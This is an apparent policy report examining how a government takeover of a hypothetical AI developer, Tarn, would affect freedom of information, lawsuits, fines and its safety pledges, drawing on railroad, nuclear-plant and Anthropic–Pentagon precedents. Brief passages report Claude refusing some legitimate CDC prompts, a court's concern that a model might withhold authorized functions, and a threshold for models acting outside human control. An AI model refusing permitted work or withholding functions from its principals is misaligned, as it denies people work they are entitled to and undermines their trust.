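A private AI company can refuse a journalist's request for its internal test results, whereas a US agency has to release records on request unless an exemption applies. The Freedom of Information Act also covers corporations that the government controls, but a takeover does not always make a company's records public. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a request for certain Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac records because nobody at the federal agency acting as the companies' conservator had read or used them, even though the agency had legal control of them.

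In Britain, freedom of information law normally covers a company automatically once the government wholly owns it, but ministers exempted Northern Rock when they nationalized it in 2008.

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a right to see the agency's records. That is much more access than California has obtained from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. But the Defense Secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

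An inspector general mostly checks whether an agency follows the law and its own rules. If the government never adopted Tarn's framework, an inspector general could describe the danger of releasing the model but could not easily call the release a violation.

The legislature has the most powerful lever because it controls the money. Congress could forbid any agency to spend funds on using a model above Tarn's threshold, and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office could check compliance. In 1984, Congress similarly barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff secretly kept the support going, partly with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran, and the public found out two years later.

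### Constitutional claims

The US Constitution mostly restrains the government, so someone with a constitutional complaint about Tarn must show that Tarn is part of the government. *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) gives the test. Amtrak, the passenger railway, refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak argued that it was a private company, and the statute that created it said it was not a government agency.

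The Supreme Court held that Congress's declaration that Amtrak is not a government agency could settle which statutes applied to Amtrak, but not whether the Constitution did. A corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes if the government creates it by special law to pursue public aims and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Congress could therefore exempt a new public AI laboratory from freedom of information requests, but not from the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

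The test fits a new laboratory better than a share takeover of Tarn, because private founders created Tarn. It fits temporary administration worst. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a free speech claim by Caroline Herron, a consultant who said Fannie Mae had ended her work because she criticised its handling of a government mortgage programme. The court rejected the claim because the government's control of Fannie Mae was not permanent.

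*Lebron* could protect a researcher at a public laboratory who wrote to a newspaper about a breached safety threshold, but nobody has a constitutional right to have an AI company respect its threshold. The protection also has large gaps. It does not cover what public employees write as part of their jobs, and it would rarely excuse publishing classified test results.

A takeover also removes one possible claimant, the company. A private Tarn could ask a court to block an order to release its shelved model, but government-appointed directors would be unlikely to do so.

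### How much secrecy takes away

The levers that outsiders gain when the state takes over a developer depend on information, and a government can classify information about a dangerous AI model more easily than information about most of its other work. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, and judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. Legislators on intelligence committees can see secret material but cannot readily tell voters about it.

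In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lost track of about 2.4 million pounds of mercury, some of which ended up in a local creek. The Energy Department published the figure in 1983, after a small local newspaper had filed a freedom of information request, and a congressional hearing followed within weeks. Freedom of information law and congressional oversight did work, but about twenty years after most of the losses. A similar delay would make them useless for stopping the release of an AI model.

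Private developers keep secrets too. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed 27, according to the complaint that Xinhua describes. SB 53 lets companies redact their reports to protect trade secrets as well as national security.

### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership can fairly argue that private developers now answer to very few people. Courts have not yet ruled on California's claims. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits have sued to stop frontier development, which suggests they saw no easier way to influence it. If Tarn were a public laboratory, a legislative committee could examine the tests on the shelved model and write a ban on its use into the next budget. Voters could remove the people who released the model.

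This argument is strongest for an openly run civilian laboratory that has a framework adopted by the government and an overseer outside its chain of command. Congress recognised the need for that separation in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory inside the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, because most of the public levers would be available only to a few officials and legislators with security clearances.

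Temporary administration may be the worst arrangement for accountability. When Fannie Mae entered conservatorship, its shareholders largely lost their power to sue on its behalf, and outsiders gained no reliable right to its records and no free speech claims against it. Congress could still question the conservator, whose agency has an inspector general. But if Tarn came under similar control, a researcher could be fired for objecting to the release of the shelved model and have no constitutional claim against Tarn, even though a government official was running it.

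## Suing or fining a government that runs the business

Even if a statute covers Tarn's new public laboratory, a court may have to dismiss a case against it because the laboratory is part of the state. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or penalize a state unless it has consented or an exception applies. This matters most when a state organ takes over the business, because people can usually still sue a state-owned company.

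A state can consent to one remedy and refuse another. Compensation covers a claimant's loss, an order requires the state to change what it is doing, and a penalty punishes the state. The table gives the main American rules, assuming that Tarn's laboratory has become a federal agency.

| Remedy | Example | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a broken contract | The testing firm never gets its thirty days with the shelved model | Allowed since 1887, usually as money only |
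| Compensation for an injury | Criminals use the released model to attack a hospital | Allowed since 1946 for employees' negligence, with large exceptions |
| Order to comply | A customer asks a court to stop an unlawful release | Generally allowed since 1976 |
| Penalty | A state fines the laboratory for breaking its own framework | Allowed only if Congress has clearly agreed to it |

The 1946 law excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, even bad ones. If officials released the model because they thought national security required it, the hospital would probably recover nothing. It might do better if an employee had carelessly left the model on an unprotected server. A court order is easier to get in principle, but the court must find that the agency is breaking a law, not just a voluntary pledge.

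### A railroad worker's wages and his penalty

President Wilson's administration took control of the railroads in December 1917. Under section 10 of the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the railroads remained subject to existing state and federal laws on carriers, except where those laws conflicted with the act or the President's orders. Shippers, passengers and workers could still sue, and no defendant could argue that the railroad was now an arm of the government. But no court could seize railroad property to satisfy a judgment.

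The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company et al. v. Ault* (1921) settled how far this consent went. Ault was dismissed from the Missouri Pacific in July 1918 with $50 in wages unpaid. Under an Arkansas statute, a railroad that did not pay a dismissed worker within seven days owed him his daily wage until it did. Ault won the $50 and a penalty of $390, or 156 days' pay, against both the company and the Director General of Railroads, who ran the system for the President.

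The Court first held that the company owed Ault nothing. Its managers had cut their ties with it and become government representatives, and it no longer controlled the trains or the staff. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that making the company pay for the government's acts would come close to exceeding Congress's constitutional power. He read "carriers" in section 10 to mean the transport systems, whoever ran them, rather than the companies that owned them. People could still sue the company over anything that happened before the takeover, but they had to sue the government over anything that happened afterwards.

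The government had not disputed that it owed the wages, so only the penalty was in dispute. Brandeis reasoned that the government had agreed to obey the laws on railroads and to compensate people its staff harmed, but "it did not undertake to punish itself", or to let a state punish it. The Arkansas courts had treated such payments as partly compensation for the delay, but Brandeis replied that this was a question of federal law and that the payment was mainly a punishment. Ault therefore kept his claim to the $50 in wages but lost the $390 penalty.

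On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Norfolk-Southern Railroad v. Owens* (1921) that another company did not have to pay a $21 state penalty for a late delivery while the government ran the railroad. After these two decisions, nobody paid the penalties.

Courts also read the government's consent to be sued narrowly in claims for compensation. In *Davis v. Donovan* (1924), one railroad's tug set another railroad's barge adrift, and the barge damaged a boat. The Director General ran both railroads, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the boat owner's claim because he had sued the Director General as operator of the wrong railroad.

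If Congress put Tarn under the same kind of control and included a provision like section 10, a customer could recover losses from the government, but California could not collect a penalty. No one could punish Tarn for the release of the shelved model either, because the company would no longer control it.

The reasoning would not apply if Tarn's own managers stayed in charge and followed government orders. Tarn might then remain liable, although the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying orders issued under it.

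The Director General thought it futile to fine the government, so he instead ordered punishment for the individual employees responsible for wilful violations. A takeover law for AI could similarly make it an offence for an official to use a model above Tarn's threshold. That would avoid the agency's immunity, but it would depend on prosecutors who work for the same government.

### How the nuclear weapons plants escaped regulation

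The government's nuclear weapons plants offer a longer record than the railroads and are more like a secret AI laboratory. Resources for the Future's *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex* explains that the Energy Department and its predecessors regulated themselves for most of their existence, on the grounds that the mission was urgent and unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991) found evidence of contamination at most or all of the weapons sites. It also found that the department had historically avoided telling the public about releases from the plants.

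In the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main federal law on hazardous waste, Congress included federal facilities. The Energy Department maintained that the Atomic Energy Act left it in charge of its own plants. Two environmental groups challenged this in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a case about Y-12, the Tennessee plant that had lost the mercury. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the waste act applied there. The plant also needed a Clean Water Act permit to discharge into local streams.

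The victory had limits. A Department of Justice opinion from the time of the lawsuit argued that some waste rules might not apply if they conflicted with nuclear secrecy or prevented the Department of Energy from doing its authorized work. A government-run AI laboratory could make the same two arguments against almost any outside test of its models.

### Fines for the past and fines for the future

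Ohio sued the Energy Department in 1986 over its uranium plant at Fernald. According to Percival's *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism*, the plant had released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over thirty-five years. The two sides settled nearly everything except whether the department had to pay penalties for past violations. Environmental Law Reporter's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) puts those penalties at $250,000.

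The department accepted that it needed permits and that courts could impose "coercive" fines on it. A coercive fine enforces a court order, and the agency can avoid it by obeying. The department denied that it owed "punitive" fines, which punish past violations.

In April 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the department. Both the waste act and the Clean Water Act allowed citizens to sue "any person", expressly including the United States, and to seek civil penalties. But the penalty sections used a general definition of "person" that excluded the United States. The majority concluded that citizens could sue the government under these acts but could not make it pay punitive fines.

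The Clean Water Act also made the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law". Justice David Souter said he could not satisfactorily explain these words, and suggested that "perhaps someone was careless". Because consent to a penalty has to be unequivocal, the Court resolved the doubt in the government's favour. Justice Byron White, dissenting in part with two colleagues, thought no clearer statement of consent could be imagined.

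The justices also disagreed about whether punitive fines were necessary. Souter thought coercive fines could hurt just as much, and he doubted that an agency would defy a court order. White cited figures showing that federal facilities broke the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry. Percival adds that without punitive fines a state must win an order or negotiate an agreement before it can make a credible threat, and that federal agencies had often broken such agreements.

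Souter's argument is weaker for AI than for pollution. When a plant leaks waste for decades, a court has time to order it to stop. If Tarn's laboratory published the shelved model for anyone to download, an order the following week could not bring the copies back, and the prospect of a fine might be the only financial deterrent. An order would be more useful against an agency that kept using the model on its own servers, if someone outside the agency found out about it.

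### Congress consents

The U.S. *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* became law less than six months after the Fernald decision. It waives the government's immunity from fines under hazardous waste law "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive". It also adds every federal agency to the definition of "person" and lets the Environmental Protection Agency take enforcement action against other agencies.

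The act was only partly a response to the Court. Both houses had already passed versions of it in 1991, the Senate by 94 votes to 3, and Percival describes the ruling as the catalyst that got them to agree on a final text. The Court had similarly held in 1976 that federal facilities did not need state pollution permits, because the laws required them to obey "requirements" rather than "all requirements." Congress added "all" the next year.

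The 1992 act also shows how much an agency can bargain for. It exempted federal agencies for three years from fines for storing waste that is both radioactive and hazardous. After that, the Energy Department remained exempt as long as it followed an approved treatment plan. No agency can face criminal punishment under the waste laws, although its employees can. The act did not change the Clean Water Act because, according to Percival, different committees were responsible for that law.

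The President can also exempt a federal facility from the waste act in the "paramount interest" of the country. In 1994, former workers at Area 51, the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, alleged that the base had burned hazardous waste in open pits. The government argued that the evidence was a state secret, and President Clinton exempted the base from having to disclose classified information about its pollution. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the workers' suit in 1998. Congress had clearly waived immunity, but the workers still could not get the evidence. A researcher suing over a classified AI model would probably have the same trouble getting evidence.

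Fines on agencies were small before the act. Percival cites a House committee's count of 27 cases in which states sought penalties under the waste act, for an average of $4,750. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the Rocky Flats weapons plant, agreed in 1992 to pay $18.5 million and not to seek reimbursement from the government. If a contractor ran Tarn's laboratory, penalties might therefore work better against the contractor than against the agency that hired it.

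It also matters whose budget a fine comes from. In a signing statement, President Bush directed agencies to pay fines from their own funds unless the law required otherwise (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). He argued that fines would lose their coercive effect if a central government fund paid them.

States still use the power. Nuclear News' *New Mexico holds DOE’s feet to fire in removal of LANL waste* (2026) reported that New Mexico was fining the Department of Energy nearly $16 million over operations at Los Alamos. In one of its orders, the state alleges violations of the waste act, according to the department's *Request for Hearing and Answer to Compliance Order* (2026). The department is contesting the orders, and it and its contractor requested hearings on 13 March, according to its *Timeline of Chromium Interim Measures*.

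### Claimants in other countries

Suppose the American laboratory releases the model and criminals use it to attack a hospital in Toronto. The hospital could not sue under the 1946 law, because it excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies to injuries suffered abroad even if officials made the harmful decision in the United States.

The hospital could sue in a Canadian court instead. States are generally immune in each other's courts, but most now recognise an exception for commercial activity. Canada also allows claims against foreign states for personal injury or property damage that occurs in Canada. The hospital might therefore have a better case at home, although it would still have to prove that the laboratory owed it a duty and caused the harm.

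American courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds, whatever its reasons, because private companies issue bonds too. By that test, a foreign government that sold access to Tarn's model would be acting commercially even if the money went to its army, but the army's use of the model for espionage would not be commercial. China gave foreign states almost complete immunity for decades but has recognised a commercial exception since January 2024. Its courts consider an activity's purpose as well as its nature, which could help a government that pleaded national security.

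The exception may not apply even when the employer is a business. Scott Nelson, an American engineer at a state hospital in Saudi Arabia, said that police jailed and beat him after he reported dangerous faults in the hospital's gas lines. In 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because his claim was based on the conduct of the police, which was not commercial activity. If a government jailed a foreign researcher for reporting a breach of Tarn's threshold, the researcher could lose an American lawsuit for the same reason.

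A takeover can give a company immunity it lacked before. If France directly acquired most of Mistral AI's shares, American law would treat the company as an instrumentality of a foreign state. Customers could still sue over ordinary sales, but claims unconnected with the company's commercial activity would become harder to bring.

Foreign claimants also find some remedies easier to get than others. American courts cannot award punitive damages against a foreign state in an ordinary commercial case, though they can award them against its legally separate companies. British courts cannot order a foreign state to do or stop doing something unless it agrees in writing. A claimant who wins compensation can usually collect it only from property the state uses for commercial purposes, which would exclude an army's servers.

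### What an AI law would need to include

The waste act bound the Energy Department, but states still needed express consent from Congress to fine the department for breaking it. Before anyone could fine a public laboratory for breaking a voluntary pledge, Congress would at least have to turn the pledge into a legal duty, apply that duty to the laboratory, and consent to penalties.

Under British law, a statute binds the Crown only if Parliament says so or clearly implies it. In 2017, in a case brought by a prisoner whose health suffered from other people's smoke, the UK Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces did not bind state prisons in England and Wales. For the same reason, a British law requiring AI developers to follow their safety frameworks might not bind a government laboratory.

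The model clause for the takeover law could address this with two more sentences: "Anyone harmed by a breach, and any state attorney general, may sue the body that controls Tarn's models. That body must pay any penalty, whether punitive or coercive, from its own budget." The clause would also need to let a judge see classified test results in private. Otherwise, secrecy could defeat claims, as it did for the workers at Groom Lake.

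Congress has consented to suits and fines against the government before, so immunity is not a permanent obstacle. It allowed compensation claims over the railroads within three months of the takeover, when millions of people depended on the railroads. It did not clearly consent to punitive fines for hazardous waste until sixteen years after the original hazardous waste act, by which time the contamination was public knowledge and more than two dozen other states had backed Ohio in court. States with their own AI laws, such as California and New York, would be the most likely to push for a similar waiver.

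## Where the pledges conflict with a government chain of command

The staff of Tarn's new public laboratory might be unable to keep the pledge even if they believed in it and needed no lawsuits or fines to make them comply. A private company can decide for itself to leave a model unused, but a state laboratory has to obey ministers, who may want to use it.

Suppose a government has transferred Tarn's business to a laboratory in its defence ministry. The laboratory has adopted the Seoul commitments and Tarn's safety framework as internal policy, and its staff want to follow both. The table shows how each paragraph of the commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, would apply in that situation.

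| Paragraph | Duty | Can a laboratory under orders carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks, considering outside evaluations as appropriate | With changes: evaluators of a secret model need clearance |
| II | Set thresholds with input from trusted actors, and monitor them | With changes: the home government is no longer an outsider |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Yes, though the safeguards may differ |
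| IV | Plan what to do at a threshold, and hold the model back if safeguards fail | It can make the plan, but it cannot promise to hold the model back if a minister can overrule it |
| V | Keep investing in safety and contribute to best practice | Yes, if the legislature pays, though secrecy limits what it can contribute |
| VI | Follow the first five paragraphs, and give people the responsibility and resources to do so | It can assign the responsibility, but an order can override the person who holds it |
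| VII | Publish how it carries out the commitments, with exceptions | With changes: classification withholds more than the exceptions allow |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play | Yes, even if they play none |

A defence laboratory might keep some of the pledges better than a company. Armed services are used to making a named person responsible for each task, and they would probably guard a trained model's files more closely than a start-up would.

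The safeguards would need more thought, because those designed for the public can block legitimate government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Tarn's laboratory would similarly have to rely less on refusals and more on vetting its users.

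### Evaluators who need clearance

If the ministry classifies a model, nobody without a security clearance can test it. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Tarn's contract gives its testing firm thirty days with each model before release, so if the firm applied for clearance when the model was ready, the clearance might come more than a year too late.

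The government also decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it. An evaluator who often reported problems might worry about losing access, and one who thought the ministry was ignoring a danger could not tell the press. Some private developers may soon face similar restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible American rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography research.

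The laboratory could keep several evaluators with security clearances ready in advance, and the legislature rather than the ministry could choose and pay them. That would preserve most of paragraph I's purpose. But under the words "as appropriate", the laboratory could also decide that outside testing of a secret model was inappropriate.

### Thresholds with the government on both sides

Officials have knowledge that can help set a threshold, such as intelligence about which groups are trying to make weapons. A takeover would make that knowledge easier to share, but the ministry that wanted to use the model would also set the threshold at which it had to stop.

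The conflict is most awkward for hacking abilities. A company treats a model's skill at breaking into networks as a danger, while an intelligence agency may want the model for that skill. The Cairo Review notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) has both an offensive and a defensive mission, and mentions reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The article also describes the US government as both an evaluator and an early user of models under the voluntary scheme of June 2026.

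Under Paragraph II, the laboratory should seek input from "trusted actors", who need not belong to the home government. It could consult an allied country's safety institute, or a health ministry that had no use for the model. It would also have to explain how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If outsiders could read these, they could more easily spot a threshold written to suit the army.

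### A minister orders deployment

Suppose the laboratory tests a new model and finds that it gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon, and that testers can bypass every safeguard. The laboratory's director wants to stop, but the defence minister thinks the model would help the army plan operations and orders its deployment.

The order might not conflict with the pledge. Paragraph IV allows deployment if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and restricting who can use a model can reduce that risk. If the minister wants two hundred vetted analysts to use the model on isolated servers, the director could reasonably agree. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, its model that reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned a broad release but initially limited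 the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

Tarn's own framework is stricter than paragraph IV, because it rules out deploying any model that gives a novice this kind of help. The ministry's lawyers would answer that the model doesn't help novices if they can't access it. That argument is fair when the only users are two hundred analysts, but it gets weaker as the army adds users, any of whom could leak access. It would also do little to justify deploying a model that crosses a threshold for acting outside human control, since vetting the users does not make the model safer.

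Now suppose the minister wants the model on a network that hundreds of thousands of soldiers use. The director concludes that the threshold is still crossed and that paragraph IV requires the laboratory to hold the model back. Whether the director can refuse depends on how the government adopted the framework:

- **Internal policy.** The order is probably lawful, because a minister who controls the policy can also make an exception to it. A civilian director who refuses can lose the job. An American officer who disobeys a lawful order commits a military offence, and thinking the order unwise is no defence.
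- **Regulation.** An American minister would have to change the regulation first. Federal law protects most civilian employees who refuse an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation, but it excludes the main intelligence agencies.
- **Statute.** The order is unlawful unless the statute allows exceptions, and the minister has to go to the legislature.

Under the internal policy, the director can comply, resign or object on the record. A director who resigns may be replaced by someone more willing to comply. A British practice suggests how to give an objection more weight. If a minister insists on spending that a department's most senior official considers improper, poor value or unworkable, the official can ask for a written direction. The official must then obey, but the public auditor receives a copy of the direction and the government normally publishes it. A similar rule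 for AI thresholds would leave the decision with the minister but make it harder to blame the laboratory or claim that nobody had noticed the danger.

Tarn's old board could also have dismissed a chief executive who refused to release a model, and then released the model. But unlike a government, a board cannot make refusal a crime, and it has to consider customers, insurers and courts, which have less influence over a ministry (see the discussion of enforcement levers).

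It is also not obvious that the director should have the final say. Voters can remove a government but not a laboratory director, and a minister may know about a military threat that the director does not. Someone who accepts this argument can still want the pledge to bind the state, but would want the legislature to impose the limit rather than the laboratory. Without such a limit, the laboratory can honestly promise only to hold back a dangerous model unless someone with authority orders otherwise, but paragraph IV promises more.

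### Publication and classification

Paragraph VII already lets signatories withhold details that would increase risk, so classification conflicts with it less than one might expect. For example, neither a company nor an army should publish the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

The conflict is over disclosing results and decisions. Suppose the laboratory wants to announce that it tested a model, found it above the threshold and shelved it. The announcement would not help anyone make a weapon, so paragraph VII would normally require it. But foreign governments could infer from it roughly what the army's models can do. Under the American classification order of 2009, officials can classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they generally do not have to weigh that damage against the public benefit. The order forbids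 classifying information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check officials' motives.

In a sentence before the numbered paragraphs, the signatories go further than in paragraph VII. They promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The laboratory could hardly publish the capabilities of a secret military model. It could still encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in any products it continued to sell, much as the Pentagon has paid outside hackers since 2016 to find flaws in its public websites.

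Paragraph VII suggests sharing unpublished details with the home government, but after a takeover the laboratory would be reporting to its own superiors. Reporting to a legislative committee or an allied government would serve the purpose better. The laboratory could also publish each year how many models it had tested, how many exceeded a threshold, and how many of those it had deployed anyway.

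### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best-documented case of a government pressing a Seoul signatory to drop a limit the company had set on its own technology. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms governing that use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block any use.

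In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

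Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

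Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused one of those statutes. The judge noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

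The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon on the second statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorized, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

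On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

The limits were terms of use for a customer, not thresholds under the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic had not claimed that Claude was too dangerous to deploy. The limit on autonomous weapons is the closer parallel to a Seoul threshold, because Anthropic judged that the model was not reliable enough for the task.

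Still, the Pentagon's position would make paragraph IV very hard for a laboratory inside the department to keep. Deploying a model above a company's threshold is often lawful, so a promise not to do it rules out a lawful use. The Pentagon would not accept such a limit from a supplier, and it seems unlikely to accept one from a laboratory it runs.

Anthropic could hold its position because it was a separate company. It stood to lose a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but it had other customers and could sue on free speech grounds. A director inside the ministry could not bring the same case on the laboratory's behalf. Even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so the company's refusal kept its own model from those uses but could not stop the government from using another company's model.

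### A request to pause research

Governments sometimes want more caution than developers do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

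VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. In *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Faisal (2026) relayed a Reuters report that all three had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's nearly at a standstill since November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They announced no pause and defended this kind of testing, arguing that it gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws.

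A minister could have stopped the same work in a public laboratory with one order, and nobody would have doubted the laboratory's cooperation. A chain of command can therefore make safety decisions faster and more reliable if its leaders want safety.

They mainly wanted to protect American secrets and communications here, which only partly overlaps with what a company's thresholds protect. The NSA also breaks codes itself. Faisal reports that the rules it was considering in December would give it a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking. Such rules would keep the findings away from criminals and foreign states, but would not stop the agency from using them.

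### Safety rules inside the armed services

The American military has kept strict safety rules for nuclear weapons for decades. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical limits for new designs. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. These limits are thresholds in much the same sense as those in the Seoul commitments, and they are more precise than most AI developers' thresholds.

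Older weapons were a harder test, because making them safe meant spending money or giving up weapons that the services wanted. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, warned that some older weapons lacked modern safety features. Many of these stayed in service anyway. One of the missiles that most worried the experts stayed on bombers kept ready for immediate take-off until 1990, when the Defense Secretary removed it.

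One of the Pentagon's basic standards also requires measures to prevent the deliberate arming or launch of a nuclear weapon, except when a competent authority directs it. The standards protect against accidents, theft and rogue officers, which commanders also want to prevent, but they do not restrain a president who decides to use a weapon. An AI laboratory could probably keep equally firm rules against theft or unauthorized use of a model. Tarn's promise is harder to keep because it would also have to hold when the minister had authorized the use.

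The Navy's nuclear reactor programme shows how a safety official can have some independence inside a chain of command. An executive order of 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, gives the programme's director an eight-year term and responsibility for reactor safety. The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and the term can end early only if the secretaries of both agree. Civilian nuclear safety experts review new reactor designs, though their advice does not bind the Navy. The programme reports that it has had no reactor accidents since its first submarine went to sea in 1955.

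If Tarn's laboratory had a director with that kind of job security, a general who wanted the shelved model could not simply have the director replaced. The defence minister would need another minister's agreement, which would take time and leave a record. The director could still lose to a president or prime minister with both ministers' support. The reactor programme has also had an easier task, since an unsafe reactor endangers the submarine's crew and makes the vessel less useful, while a dangerous AI model may be what the army wants.

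## Whether state-owned companies keep voluntary codes

A laboratory's new owner might let Tarn's promise lapse even if the laboratory could keep it and no minister ordered otherwise. No government is known to have taken over a company that had signed the Seoul commitments. The closest evidence comes from companies that had signed voluntary codes on the environment and human rights before a state took control of them.

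Three energy companies have fairly good records of keeping voluntary codes after state takeovers: YPF, which Argentina took over in 2012; Uniper, which Germany took over in December 2022; and EDF, which France fully renationalized in 2023. In each case the state acquired shares, so the company remained the same legal person and nobody had to sign its codes again. The companies kept most of their codes and strengthened some targets, but Uniper postponed a climate target while planning more gas plants, which the German government wanted.

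### YPF

In April 2012, Argentina's government moved to seize 51% of YPF, the country's largest oil company, from the Spanish company Repsol. YPF had belonged to the UN Global Compact since 2005. Members promise to follow ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report regularly on their progress. They can lose their membership if they don't report, but they are responsible for the content of their own reports.

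YPF stayed in the Compact, but its reporting was patchy under both owners, according to the UN Global Compact's *Company Information*. It filed nothing between June 2008 and June 2010, and no report in the nineteen months before the takeover. Its first report under state control, in December 2012, was rated "Learner" because it missed some of the minimum requirements. YPF sent a "grace letter", a request for more time, before each of its first five reports under state control. From 2018 to 2021, its reports earned the top rating, "Advanced".

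It is hard to credit or blame the state for any of this. The gap in reporting began under Repsol, and the Compact did not rate YPF's earlier reports, so there is no rating from before the takeover to compare with "Learner". By the time the ratings improved, Argentina also had a different president.

Other commitments changed little on paper. YPF's *Responsabilidad Social 2011*, which covers the last full year under Repsol, includes a plan to follow ISO 26000, an international guide to social responsibility, from 2012. In the *Sustainability Report 2016*, YPF's chairman endorsed the Compact's ten principles and the Paris climate agreement.

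The government gave up very little by staying in the Compact. The takeover law made self-sufficiency in oil and gas a national goal, and the Compact's ten principles do not limit how much oil a company can extract. YPF could therefore expand drilling in the Vaca Muerta shale field and still earn the top rating.

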